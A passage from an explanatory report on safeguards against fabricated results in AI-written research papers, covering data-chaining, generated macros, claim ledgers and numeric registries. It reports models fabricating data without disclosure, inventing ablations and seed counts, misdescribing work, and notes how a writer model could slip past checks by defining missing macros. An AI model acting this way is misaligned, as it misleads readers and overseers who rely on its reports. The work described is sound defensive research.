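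Ye and colleagues give a good argument against relying on such prompts, which is that "do not fabricate" is advice the model may or may not follow. They prefer controls that it can't bypass. PaperClaw has one for references. A program builds the bibliography from scholarly databases, and a validator checks each entry before the writer can cite it. Another program checks page limits, formatting, missing figures and undefined citations. The modes that run code give the writer a structured record of experimental results, but Ye and colleagues describe no program that checks the numbers in the finished draft against that record.

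Their evaluation doesn't measure how well the prompts work either. Anthropic's Claude rated papers from several systems for qualities such as soundness and clarity, but the evaluation didn't count fabricated results. One PaperClaw draft with no measured results received an overall score of 3.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a completed autonomous paper. Although a low score is reasonable for a paper without results, inventing them could close much of that gap, as it raised scores in Jr. AI Scientist, because Claude was given only the paper.

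### Later tests of prompts

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what happens when a prompt puts less pressure on an agent to finish. Seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were given three tasks whose data files were empty or severely insufficient. Each model attempted each task three times under each of two prompts, for 63 runs per prompt. One prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before it had completed a report. The other left out these demands.

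| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Fabricated data without disclosing it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure made the agents much more open about what they had done, but hardly changed how often they completed the task with made-up data. In one case, Claude received a file with column headings but no measurements. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the file.

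Yang and colleagues used only three tasks for this comparison, judged the outputs themselves and did not measure how consistent their judgments were. Their experiment also removed a demand to finish, whereas Jr. AI Scientist added a ban on inventing results. The experiment suggests that a reviewer's request can affect how openly a writer acknowledges a gap, but it doesn't show how well a ban works.

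The experiment by Jha and colleagues comes closer, because it kept the data fixed and changed the writing rules. As described earlier, they found that banning fabrication and providing a placeholder for gaps greatly reduced invented results. In a citation test that pressured models to cover a topic, those with ordinary prompts fabricated up to 25% of their references and never reported a gap in the evidence. Models given rules that tied citations to the supplied evidence fabricated none and marked the gaps.

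Instructions worked better in these tests than they apparently did in Jr. AI Scientist. One possible reason is that Jha and colleagues gave the models a simple way to show a gap, while the revision prompt in Jr. AI Scientist encouraged the agent to present the gap as a strength. The tasks in these tests were also much smaller than writing a whole paper, so the difference may have other causes.

Neither experiment compares a ban with better information about the results. A researcher could test this by giving the same writer the same drafts and reviewer comments, with and without the ban, and with either brief or detailed summaries. Checking each revision against the result files would show how much each remedy helps, and whether the ban still helps once the writer has all the existing results.

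## data-to-paper: every number linked to the code that produced it

PaperClaw strictly checks references but not results. An older system, data-to-paper, makes the model attach a link to every number in the Results section, and a program checks the links. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues presented the system in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* in April 2024, four months before the first version of The AI Scientist appeared. Most of the team worked at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. NEJM AI published a revised account that December, which added a harder dataset to the tests.

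### From a dataset to a paper

data-to-paper analyses existing data and runs no experiments of its own. A person supplies a dataset, such as a health survey, with a description of its contents, and the system tests a statistical hypothesis on it. The raw result files are therefore the output files of the analysis code. The user can set the research goal or leave the choice to the model. In autopilot mode the system works alone, with a person only approving each step, while in copilot mode the person can also comment on the work.

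The process has 17 steps. The model first writes code to explore the data, searches the literature and chooses a goal, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It then writes the analysis code, which data-to-paper runs, and more code to turn the output into tables. After a second literature search, the model writes the paper section by section, and a program assembles the parts.

Each step is a separate conversation with the model. A program opens it with a role ("You are a scientist who needs to write literature search queries"), some products of earlier steps and an instruction to create a new product. The program extracts the product from the model's answer and checks it against fixed rules. If the product fails, the program tells the model what the problem is and has it try again. If the model still can't fix the problem, the program can switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For some steps, another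 copy of the model then reviews the product.

The code goes through more checks than the text. The program looks for required sections in the code, catches errors and warnings when the code runs, and verifies that the output files exist and contain what they should. It also restricts the standard statistics packages to block mistakes the models often made. The reviewing model can catch errors that these rules miss. In one run on diabetes data, the reviewer objected that the analysis ignored confounding variables, which can create a misleading association between two other variables. The model then added sex, education and income to the analysis.

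### What each step may see

The developers decided in advance which earlier products each step receives. For example, when the model writes queries for the second literature search, it receives four products, including the draft title and abstract.

Ifargan and colleagues give two reasons for this selection. First, they expect a model to hallucinate less when it doesn't have to separate relevant from irrelevant material, which they support with a general survey of hallucination, not a test of their own system. Second, a program that controls everything the writer is given can label beforehand every place from which the writer could properly take a number.

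The selection also helps prevent mix-ups like the Prism score, which came from the wrong stage of the search. In data-to-paper, the model may write many versions of the analysis code, but the coding step passes on only the final version and its output files, so the writer has no scores from abandoned versions to report.

This works partly because the research is simple. A study with one analysis and a few tables has few results to sort, whereas a paper that compares a method with its ablations needs the scores of both. Too narrow a selection could also leave out a number the paper needs, as a short result summary can.

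### How data-chaining works

Ifargan and colleagues call a paper "data-chained" if a reader can click on a number in the text and follow links back to the code that produced it. The method uses a standard LaTeX feature that lets an author mark one place in a document as a target and link to it from elsewhere.

Before the model writes the Results section, a program labels every number in the source material. The model sees the labeled numbers and is instructed to wrap each number it writes in a link to the matching label, but it still types the digits itself. A program then checks that every number in the section has a link and that the link's target matches the label in the source material. If a link is missing or mismatched, the program reports the problem to the model, which must correct the text.

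This is stricter than telling the model not to invent data, because an invented score has no label of its own. If the model gives it another number's label, the score won't match the number that label refers to.

Papers also contain numbers that appear in no output file, such as a percentage calculated from a proportion. For these, the model can write a formula and a short explanation as `\num(<formula>, "explanation")`. The values inside the formula need links too. When the program compiles the paper, it calculates the result, inserts it into the text, and lists the formula and explanation in an appendix called "Notes".

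Code inserts the numbers in the tables. In the text, the model types the numbers that come straight from the source material. For numbers that need a calculation, the model chooses the formula, and the program calculates and inserts the result. In the earlier example of a gain from 82.1 to 84.3, the program would correctly calculate a relative gain of 2.7%.

If the source material lacks a value that the model needs, the model must write "[unknown]". The program detects this placeholder and aborts the entire research cycle. No paper with a gap reaches a reader, but the user loses the rest of the run over a single missing value. Jha and colleagues also gave their models a placeholder, though theirs stayed in the draft for a person to see.

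### Following 75.65% back to the survey

*Combined Impact of Physical Activity and Diet on Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a paper that data-to-paper produced in October 2024, uses a 2015 US telephone survey with 253,680 responses. According to its Results section, 75.65% of participants had engaged in physical activity in the past 30 days. Under the scheme that Ifargan and colleagues describe, a reader could trace this number as follows.

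1. **The text.** The source material gives the value as a proportion, so the writer needs a formula to turn it into a percentage, such as `\num(0.7565 * 100, "proportion to percent")`. The program calculates 75.65 and prints it. Clicking on the number leads to the Notes.
2. **The note.** It shows the formula and the explanation. The value 0.7565 links to the table that contains it.
3. **The table.** The row "Physical Activity" has a mean of 0.7565. A line under the table explains that 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, so the mean is the share of people who answered yes. The table links to the output file behind it.
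4. **The output file.** It holds the means and standard deviations as the analysis code saved them, and it links to the part of the code that created it.
5. **The code.** These lines calculate the mean of the survey column `PhysActivity`.

A number that needs no conversion has no note. For example, the same paper reports the 253,680 responses directly. In another run on this dataset, the model's code counted the rows of the cleaned data and saved the count in a file of additional results, along with a measure of how well the statistical model fit the data.

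The chain ends at the code and the user's data, so it can't show whether the survey respondents answered truthfully or whether someone prepared the data file correctly.

### What a correct link does not check

The diabetes paper also has an error that data-chaining would not prevent. It reports a "significant odds ratio less than one" for the combination of physical activity and daily fruit, and gives the value as -0.1718. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, here diabetes, under two conditions, and it can't be negative. The number is actually a coefficient from a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds ratio is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that coefficient, which is 0.84.

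A link from −0.1718 to the regression output would pass the check despite the wrong description, because the number itself is correct. Ifargan and colleagues say the formulas can be used to convert regression coefficients to odds ratios, but the model has to identify that a conversion is needed. The mistake is fairly harmless here, since a negative coefficient does correspond to an odds ratio below one.

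Misattributed numbers can get through in the same way. The table in the diabetes paper gives 0.6343 for daily fruit and 0.8114 for daily vegetables. If the writer swapped them in the text but kept the correct label on each number, both links would be valid, because the check compares a number only with its source and not with the sentence around it. A person who clicked on either number would land in the wrong row of the table and could notice the mistake at once, so the links make such errors easier to find but don't rule them out.

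The program cannot check a false claim that contains no number, like the unsupported comparison of scoring formulas in the GL-MCM paper. Ifargan and colleagues also describe the labels and the check only for the Results section, and a model can overstate a result when repeating it in the abstract or discussion.

### Sound tables and unsound papers

For their first test, Ifargan and colleagues let the system choose its own goals. It wrote five papers about the diabetes survey and five about Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress, taking about an hour for each. The researchers then checked by hand whether each analysis was sound and whether every numerical statement matched the output.

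In all 10 papers, the tables correctly reported the results of the analysis, and the text cited the key values correctly. Two papers still had major errors. One drew conclusions about physical activity and glycaemic control (how well people with diabetes manage their blood sugar), but its survey data record only whether a person has diabetes. Its analysis was correct, and the error came from a hallucination in the step that set the goal. In the other, a faulty analysis produced unfounded claims about party affiliation and Twitter interactions.

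In further tests, the researchers gave the system the goals and data of two published medical studies. One examined how a guideline change affected newborns' treatment and outcomes. The other compared machine learning models and simple formulas for predicting how deep to insert a child's breathing tube. The researchers could make the second task easier by asking the system for fewer models.

| Task in autopilot mode | Papers | Papers with errors |
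|---|---|---|
| Diabetes survey, goal chosen by the system | 5 | 1 |
| Congress on Twitter, goal chosen by the system | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment of newborns | 10 | 2, one of them with a wrong overall conclusion |
| Tube depth, two machine learning models | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Tube depth, one machine learning model and one formula | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Tube depth, four machine learning models and three formulas | 10 | 9 |

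The error rate was 10–20% for the simple comparisons and 90% for the broadest. With 10 papers per task, a single paper changes the rate by 10 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the jump to 9 out of 10 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The dataset added for the journal version recorded coronavirus infections among healthcare workers in two files, with time intervals of uneven length. Working alone, the system made major mistakes with these data, merging the files incorrectly or combining the time intervals in a way that distorted them.

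Two or three one-sentence human comments per run were enough to produce accurate papers in all three attempts at the broadest tube-depth task. One sound paper on the infection data took about 15 short comments. Ifargan and colleagues note that how much such comments help depends on the commenter's expertise.

Broader tasks needed more rounds of automatic feedback before the analysis code passed its checks. Ifargan and colleagues suggest that users could treat a high number of rounds as a warning that the goal is too difficult.

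### Why the error rates do not measure data-chaining

Ifargan and colleagues state in the journal version that they produced the manuscripts behind these error rates before adding data-chaining, so the rates don't measure how well the links work. The human-assisted papers on the broadest tube-depth task did have links, but human comments could also have affected their accuracy. Ifargan and colleagues report no comparison of the same task with and without chaining.

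Such a comparison might well have shown little difference on these tasks, because the numbers in the first 10 papers already matched the analysis without any links. This may be because code made the tables and the writer saw only a small selection of results, though the tests don't separate the effects of these features. A fairer test of chaining would use a writer that often invents or confuses numbers, such as the one in Jr. AI Scientist.

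The failures were mainly errors in data handling and statistics, with some in interpretation. Linking each number to its code doesn't fix these errors. If the code merges two files incorrectly, every number in the paper can be correctly linked to that code and still be wrong. FabScore, a later audit of several systems, examines how often errors begin before the writing stage.

The links could still help a reviewer find the faulty lines faster by letting them jump from a suspicious result to the code behind it. Ifargan and colleagues developed the links because checking the papers by hand took so much effort, but they don't report how much time the links save or how many more errors reviewers find with them.

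The error rates also come from old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, so they probably overstate how often a model of late 2026 would fail at the same tasks. The results depend strongly on the model. When the researchers ran the goal-setting step 10 times each with GPT-3.5 and the open model Llama 2, GPT-3.5 used only factors that the diabetes data contained, while Llama 2 in every run brought in factors or information that the data lacked.

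However, the researchers tested their descriptions of the datasets and goals in pilot runs and reworded whatever the models misunderstood. They found that less explicit descriptions could lead to more errors, so a user who uploads a poorly documented file to the same system with the same models should expect worse results than those in the table.

### How others have described the approach

The *data-to-paper* entry in an online catalogue of AI research systems calls the data-chained design unique among the projects listed. A talk at PyData (2025), a conference in Tel Aviv, presented data-chaining as a new standard for verifiability and repeated that 80 to 90% of papers on simple tasks were correct. That percentage comes from the papers without data-chained links, so it is not evidence for the links.

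The broader aim also appears in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), which surveys machines that automate science and lists complete provenance among the requirements for developing them. Some later pipelines go further than data-to-paper by forbidding the model to type any result. They instead use macros, short commands that a program replaces with the recorded values.

Kishony Lab doesn't present traceability as a guarantee that a paper is right. On the download page for *data-to-paper*, the lab recommends the software for relatively simple goals and datasets, warns that the process is "NOT error-proof" and asks for an expert in the subject to vet every manuscript.

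## Generated macros and claim ledgers: papers in which no result is typed

In data-to-paper, the model attaches a link to every number in the Results section but still types many of the digits. Some papers from 2026 have a program supply the digits instead. The writer puts a macro such as `\BaselineAccuracy` where a number belongs, and LaTeX replaces it with a value that another program has taken from a result file. A claim ledger maps each numerical claim to the file its value came from and the place in that file.

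The two most detailed accounts come from papers about testing AI agents. Language models helped draft the text, but people directed both studies, so neither is the work of an AI scientist pipeline. Both papers show that the method is practical for a long paper with hundreds of results. Neither counts the errors that ordinary writing would have introduced, so they can't show how many the method prevents.

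### Documents that compute their own numbers

The idea is older than language models. Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch introduced in 2002, lets an author put R code inside a LaTeX document. R runs the code and inserts the output, so correcting the data also corrects the tables and sentences that depend on it. Yihui Xie's knitr, from about a decade later, works the same way but supports more languages and document formats, and can save the results of slow calculations.

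SymGen (2023) applied the idea to text written by language models. The model receives structured data, such as a table of sports statistics, and writes a reference to a field wherever it would otherwise write that field's value. A program then fills in the values, and a reader can trace each one to its field. The model can't miscopy a value this way, but it can still refer to the wrong field.

### EnvOS: generated numbers and pre-written sentences

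*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle a record that changes during a task. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment after the location had changed. It succeeded on 2 of 16 tasks with a reminder to check the location, and on 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location.

According to Kadu and colleagues, every quantitative statement in the paper is a macro from their claim ledger. Each entry holds a value, the files it came from, the unit of analysis and the method of aggregation. It also holds a hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents that changes if anybody edits the file.

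A single build command copies any files that are still changing, regenerates the ledger, tables and figures, compiles the paper, and then recalculates every ledger entry. The build fails if an input is missing, if a frozen file has changed or if the text uses a macro that the ledger doesn't define. In one offline run of the supplementary package, the programs recalculated all 2,319 entries and reproduced all 61 generated tables byte for byte.

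The researchers also automated some of the wording. Before the results came in, they wrote sentences for each possible outcome, with slots for the numbers, and fixed the rules for choosing among them. A program then selected the sentences for the Results section and the conclusion. For the clinic experiment, it chose a sentence saying that the displayed location increased success but that the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the reminder. The abstract and introduction state the conclusions more briefly, with numbers from the ledger.

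Sentences match their templates less closely than numbers match their files. In the appendix, the selected clinic sentence compares the displayed location with "the verification reminder and source link", while the Results section has "this cue-and-link panel". The meaning is the same, but a strict comparison of the two texts would have failed.

The ledger also kept an error in a result file out of the paper. For an experiment on insurance claims, the file stored a confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.91, which came from a faulty formula that the researchers had already corrected elsewhere in their code. A program that copied the stored interval would have repeated the error. The ledger program recalculated the interval with the correct formula and printed 0.37 to 0.92. The difference changes no conclusion, but it is a good reason to calculate reported statistics from the rawest data available.

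Strict checks can also delay experiments. An edit to the program that generates the paper changed the hash of a sealed rule, and the launch program then blocked an experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 from resuming. The experiment stalled for about nine hours and reached its deadline with 21 of 51 planned runs counted. Kadu and colleagues draw no inference from it and don't say whether it would otherwise have finished.

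People still decided what the paper should claim and which results to accept. Kadu and colleagues rechecked the outcomes with separate programs, but they wrote those programs themselves and state that this is not an independent audit. The archived records were not enough to recalculate one part of the clinic score, whether a booking fitted the agent's calendar, so that part rests on assumptions about the design.

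### A ledger of 420 table cells

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many irrelevant ones added. Scripts generated the tables from frozen result files, and another script produced a claim ledger with 420 rows. Each row lists a value, the file and place it came from, the script that produced it and a verification status.

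The script that creates the ledger marks every row "unverified" and can't mark any as verified. A separate program later made three comparisons:

- It opened each source file at the recorded place and found the ledger's value there in 420 of 420 cases.
- It regenerated ten output files from the frozen results, and all ten were byte-identical to the originals.
- It searched the manuscript for the ledger's values and found 401. The other 19 were intermediate values.

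No person other than the author has signed off the rows. Sánchez lists this as the remaining step.

The ledger covers less than the main text suggests. According to the reproducibility section, it maps every numeric claim, but the appendix describes one row per measured table cell, all from six table files. The ledger therefore omits the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.43, which appears only in the text and a figure. None of the three comparisons would detect an invented number in a sentence. The third checks whether each ledger value appears in the manuscript, but catching an invented number requires checking whether each number in the manuscript appears in the ledger.

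Sánchez also found that exact reproduction can hide a faulty measurement, since the scripts would reproduce the same scores every time even if the questions or grading were flawed. Two of the 41 questions were defective. Irrelevant documents clearly lowered accuracy for four of the six models when all 41 questions were included, but for only two models when the defective questions were removed. On another question, the grading program required a detail that the question had not asked for. It marked 12 of the 36 answers correct, all from the three models that happened to include the detail.

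### A writing stage that types no results

An AI scientist pipeline could combine these methods as follows.

1. When the experiments end, a program copies the raw result files into a read-only folder and records a hash of each.
2. The program gives every value a descriptive key that names the method, dataset and measure. It stores the key in a ledger with the file, the place in the file and any calculation.
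3. It generates the macros and the results tables from the ledger.
4. A language model receives the keys, their descriptions and their values, and writes the prose with keys in place of numbers.
5. A program searches the prose for digits and number words. It returns any sentence that contains one to the model, unless the number is on a list of exceptions.
6. LaTeX compiles the paper, and the build stops if a macro has no definition.
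7. A program rebuilds the numbers and tables from the frozen files and compares them with those in the finished paper.

In the earlier example, the new method scored 83.9, 84.3 and 84.7 on dataset A, and the baseline scored 82.1 in a single run. The ledger would contain these entries:

| Key | Printed value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `NewAccMeanA` | 84.3 | Mean of the new method's three scores |
| `NewAccSdA` | 0.4 | Standard deviation of those scores |
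| `NewRunsA` | 3 | Count of those scores |
| `BaseAccA` | 82.1 | The baseline's score |
| `BaseRunsA` | 1 | Count of baseline scores |
| `GainPointsA` | 2.2 | Unrounded mean minus the baseline's score |

The keys contain no digits because LaTeX normally allows only letters in the name of a command. EnvOS has the same restriction and uses names such as `BGtwo`. The model would write:

```
On dataset A, the new method reached \NewAccMeanA\%
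(runs: \NewRunsA), which is \GainPointsA{} points better
than the baseline's \BaseAccA\% (runs: \BaseRunsA).
```

The compiled sentence reads, "On dataset A, the new method reached 84.3% (runs: 3), which is 2.2 points better than the baseline's 82.1% (runs: 1)." If a bug fix raises the baseline's score to 82.6%, the next build prints the new score and a gain of 1.7 points without anyone editing the sentence.

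But if the fix raises the baseline to 85.0, the sentence will read "-0.7 points better", because the word "better" also depends on the results. A safer macro would print the whole phrase "2.2 points better", and the program would choose "better" or "worse" based on the sign of the difference and whether higher scores are good. That would have prevented the "3.3% improvement" that version 1 of The AI Scientist reported when an error measure rose.

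The model can better judge which results matter, as a Results section requires, if it sees the values. It could write without seeing them, as the plotting model in version 2 does with the headline scores, but a plotting script doesn't have to identify the important results. A model that sees the values can also type them, so the search for digits in step 5 is necessary.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

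EnvOS has most of this procedure, including the frozen files, the ledger, the generated macros and the final recalculation. But Kadu and colleagues' list of failures doesn't include a digit typed directly into the text. Without a check for typed digits, keeping typed results out of the paper depends on the writers' discipline.

Other 2026 papers include parts of the procedure. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) describes a ledger that gives the file and exact location for each printed number. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, an agent set up macros for its own paper. Its final check found 355 macros with real values, none with fallback values, and no leftover words such as "pending" or "TBD". This is the closest case to an AI scientist pipeline, though the agent was checking its own work.

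The traceability in Paper Pilot is mostly a proposal. Jha and colleagues want every reported number to be traceable to a code version, a hash of the data, a random seed, a description of the computing environment and the execution logs. They also define eight points where a person must approve the work. But they implement Paper Pilot as a system prompt for ordinary chat models. A prompt can instruct a model to request a hash, but a prompt can't calculate the hash or stop a build when the hash is wrong. Their preliminary test on results didn't trace any number back to code or logs.

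### Years, settings and published results

A ban on every digit would rule out "in 2026", "Section 3" and any model name with a version number. A list of exceptions can allow exact strings like these, but exempting whole classes of numbers is riskier. For example, an exemption for small whole numbers would have allowed the false claim of three seeds in the LoCoOp paper by Jr. AI Scientist.

Experimental settings also need macros, even though they aren't results. The same LoCoOp paper reported 16 training images per class, but the experiment used one. A program can read the number of images, the learning rate and the GPU type from the configuration file and the logs, just as it reads an accuracy.

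Results from other papers have no raw result file in the pipeline. They can go in a separate file, under keys that begin with `Cited`, with the title of the source and the place where each value appears. Somebody still has to copy them correctly. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), code writes every results table, and the only table made by hand is the comparison with related work.

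### "Nearly doubled" and rounded numbers

The phrase "nearly doubled" is a quantitative claim even though it contains no digits. The search can include words such as "doubled", "half", "twice" and "most", but not every vague comparison, and the GL-MCM paper's unsupported "marginally better" could easily pass. One solution is to give such phrases keys too, so that a program prints "nearly doubled" only if a ratio lies between, say, 1.8 and 2.0, and otherwise returns the sentence to the writer. The thresholds require judgment, but somebody can set them before seeing the results, as Kadu and colleagues did with the rules for their sentences.

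Rounding can make correct numbers look inconsistent. In Sánchez's study, GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, and the paper gives the drop as 4.1 points, although subtracting the printed percentages gives 4.0. The underlying scores are 102 and 97 correct answers out of 123, and their difference, 4.07 points, rounds to 4.1. The same mismatch occurs with two of the other five models. A writer that changed the 4.1 to 4.0 would make the paper less accurate, and a program that checked the subtraction using the printed values would wrongly flag it as an error.

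The ledger should therefore store unrounded values, calculate with them and round only when printing. It should also store the number of decimal places to print. Zhang's check compares each number at its stated precision and rejects any percentage given without its denominator, so a reader can tell whether 50% means one run out of two or 500 out of 1,000.

### Missing values and old files

The model might write `\BaseAccSdA` for the baseline's standard deviation on dataset A, even though the baseline ran only once and has no standard deviation. LaTeX reports an error, but in the mode that automated builds often use, it continues and produces a PDF with a blank where the number should be. A program that fills gaps with zero would do more harm, because readers would take "82.1 ± 0.0" to mean that repeated runs gave identical scores.

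Stopping the build prevents both outcomes. Either the pipeline must run the baseline again with other seeds, or the writer must remove the claim. While experiments are still running, a visible gap is more practical because people can read and comment on the rest of the draft. In EnvOS, an undefined macro stops the build, but numbers from an experiment that has no results yet appear as "pending". A final build should reject any remaining "pending", or the paper should state that the experiment didn't finish.

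The writer must not be able to define a missing result macro itself. LaTeX allows macro definitions anywhere in a document, so after a failed build the model could add a line that sets `\BaseAccSdA` to 0.4. The paper would then compile, and a search that ignored definitions would miss the invented number. LaTeX also has a command that supplies a fallback value only if no definition exists, and the agent in *Into the Unknown* counted these fallbacks. A pipeline should accept definitions of result macros only from the generated file, which the writer should not have permission to change.

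Old files are a different problem because their values were once correct. A hash can show that a file has changed since the freeze, but not that it was already out of date then. The ledger must therefore also record the version of the code that produced each result, and step 1 should accept only results from the version the paper describes.

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), which covers 1,445 trials, generates its tables from append-only ledgers. Its release still includes retired plots, though, and it relies on readers to heed a warning not to cite them. A list of hashes can also become incomplete, so the build check in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) looks for source files without a recorded hash. Otherwise, the comparison would miss files added after the build.

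### A correct macro in the wrong sentence

The Prism paper by version 2 of The AI Scientist reported 25.39, the score of an ablation run, as its headline result. With macros, the ablation score might have the key `AblateInitScore`, and the selected program's score of 22.79 might have the key `SelectedScore`. If the writer puts `\AblateInitScore` in the abstract, the build still succeeds, because the key exists, the file is unchanged and nobody has typed a digit.

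The descriptive key helps a little, because anyone who reads the LaTeX source will see the word "Ablate" in a sentence about the final method. An automated check can do more by restricting where keys may appear, for example by allowing only the selected program's scores in the abstract. This rule would have caught the Prism error, though it would need exceptions for baselines and for papers whose main finding is an ablation.

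*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) gives the model even less freedom. It compares two ways of writing a statistical report. In one, the model chooses values from the evidence to fill slots in a template. In the other, a program fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength before the model starts. The program then writes all the numerical content, and the model adds short connecting paragraphs. This prevents the model from choosing the wrong score for a sentence, but it limits the report to the kinds of claim its designers anticipated.

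A paper whose numbers are all correct can still make false claims in its prose. While helping Sánchez prepare his paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files but also made three unsupported claims about the study. For instance, it misdescribed the purpose of a script and said that the paper had no test with long chains of reasoning. Sánchez noticed the inconsistencies and checked the source documents. One episode can't establish an error rate, but a check on numbers could not have caught the false description of the script.

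A build with macros also can't detect a false value in the result files. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured this limit with a program that compares each reported number with its source. The program flagged all 49 test reports in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. It flagged none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result, which a macro would also have copied into the paper. A language model from a different company than the writer model flagged 23 of those 25, and later inspection found that 21 of its objections identified the actual fault.

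## AutoResearchClaw: a registry of executed values and rejection of unmatched numbers

In AutoResearchClaw, a language model types numbers into a draft, and a program then checks them against a numeric registry, a list of the values that the experiments produced. Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and other institutions built this open-source system, described in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Qiu and colleagues found no fabricated values in the papers they inspected from versions with the registry. When Meng and colleagues reran the system's code in the audit that also covered AI Scientist-v2, they could reproduce the reported score for only 5 of 12 papers. The two results are compatible because a number can match the registry and still fail to reproduce.

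### From experiment results to a checked draft

The pipeline has 23 stages. In the early ones, language models search the literature, debate hypotheses and design an experiment. The system then writes the code, runs it, repairs failures and decides whether to continue, adjust the experiment or start again with a new hypothesis. Once it decides to continue, a program builds the registry from the results and the system starts writing the paper.

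The registry organises values by condition, meaning a method or variant under comparison. For each condition, it stores the mean, the standard deviation and the measurement from each seed. In the earlier example, the new method's entry would contain the mean of 84.3, the standard deviation of 0.4 and the three scores 83.9, 84.3 and 84.7. The baseline's entry would contain its single score of 82.1.

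The numbers then pass through these steps:

1. A program fills LaTeX tables with values from the registry and adds the tables to the drafting prompt.
2. The model writes the paper. It can read the registry but not change it.
3. AI reviewers comment on the draft, and the model revises it.
4. A program extracts every numerical claim from the text and looks for a match in the registry.
5. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the program rejects the document. In any other section, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

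Checking after the revision matters because the agent in Jr. AI Scientist invented ablations in response to reviewers, which a check of the first draft alone would have missed. Unlike data-to-paper, which asks the model to write "[unknown]" when a value is missing, AutoResearchClaw doesn't rely on the model to flag missing values.

Another safeguard stops the pipeline before it writes a paper if the experiments produced no usable metric. Liu and colleagues ran the system 70 times, on ten topics at seven levels of human involvement. Thirteen runs produced no valid paper, and this safeguard stopped 11 of them. Some of the 11 lacked a software package or couldn't load a dataset, while others had planned more experiments than the time allowed. In the early version of The AI Scientist, similarly missing results could lead the writing stage to invent a whole table.

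Liu and colleagues think the block is correct but too blunt, because it treats a missing package the same way as a flawed design. They propose letting the system write a draft that states the cause of the failure at the top and in the limitations section.

### Why a match must stay within one condition

A program that accepts any number in the registry will accept many false sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each claim only with the values for its own condition. The table applies both rules to the earlier example.

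| Sentence in the draft | Match anywhere | Match within the condition | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new method reaches 84.3%." | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| "The baseline reaches 84.3%." | Accept | Reject | No, this is the new method's score |
| "The baseline's standard deviation is 0.4." | Accept | Reject | No, the baseline ran only once |
| "The new method's mean is 84.7%." | Accept | Accept | No, this is its best seed |
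| "The new method reaches 85.6%." | Reject | Reject | No, no run produced this score |

Searching the whole registry catches fewer invented numbers as a study grows. Suppose a study has 20 conditions with three seeds each, so the registry holds 80 accuracies, including the means. If these were spread at random over the 100 one-decimal values from 80.0 to 89.9, an invented accuracy in that range would match at least one of them about 55% of the time (1 − 0.99^80). If the search covered only the four accuracies of a single condition, the chance would be about 4%. Searching the whole registry is even worse at catching misattributed numbers, because they always match a value somewhere in it. *Beyond fabrication* reports that such a search accepts almost all of them.

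Checking each number against the values from only one condition would have caught the Prism error in AI Scientist-v2, provided that the program searched for 25.39 among the selected solution's scores rather than the ablation's. But the program must first work out which condition a number belongs to. This is easy in a table with labelled rows and harder in a sentence such as "It outperforms the simpler variant, which reaches 82.1%." Liu and colleagues don't explain how their program does this.

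The row with 84.7 shows a remaining gap. The registry stores results from individual seeds as well as means, so the best seed's result counts as a valid value for the right condition. To reject the sentence, the program must also recognise that the sentence claims to give a mean. Liu and colleagues describe matching by condition but not by type of statistic.

### Rounding and calculated numbers

Liu and colleagues do not specify a numerical tolerance for a match or a rule for numbers calculated from registry values. Both affect how much protection the registry offers.

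Exact matching would reject a correctly rounded "84%" when the registry contains 84.3. But a 1% tolerance around each entry would accept any accuracy from about 83.1 to 85.5 for the new method, because the registry includes results from its individual seeds. That range is wider than the gap between many competing methods. It is safer to compare numbers at the precision used in the text, as Zhang's check does.

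Calculated numbers are harder to check. The gain of 2.2 points in the example is correct, but it is not a mean, standard deviation or seed measurement. A program that accepted only stored values would reject any abstract that stated such a gain, as abstracts very often do. Trying every possible subtraction would make the program accept almost any number, because 80 accuracies have 3,160 pairwise differences. A registry could avoid this guesswork by using linked formulas like those in data-to-paper and checking each formula's inputs by condition.

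### Keeping false values out of the registry

The registry is only useful if its values come from real experiments. A program that reports an accuracy of 0.95 without training a model would add an invented number to the registry. AutoResearchClaw has several guards against this.

Before the experiment runs, a program checks its code for metric values that are hardcoded instead of calculated, and for ablations with identical code. The experiment then runs in an isolated container without network access, so the code can't download precomputed results. Common datasets are already in the container, which may also make agents less likely to generate synthetic data when a download fails, as Goodfire's agents did.

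The code can report metrics only through a measuring harness, a small Python module that it can use but not edit. This stops the code from redefining how the system records a score, but not necessarily from passing a false value to the harness. The inspection for hardcoded values should catch an obvious constant, but a program could disguise one by adding random noise.

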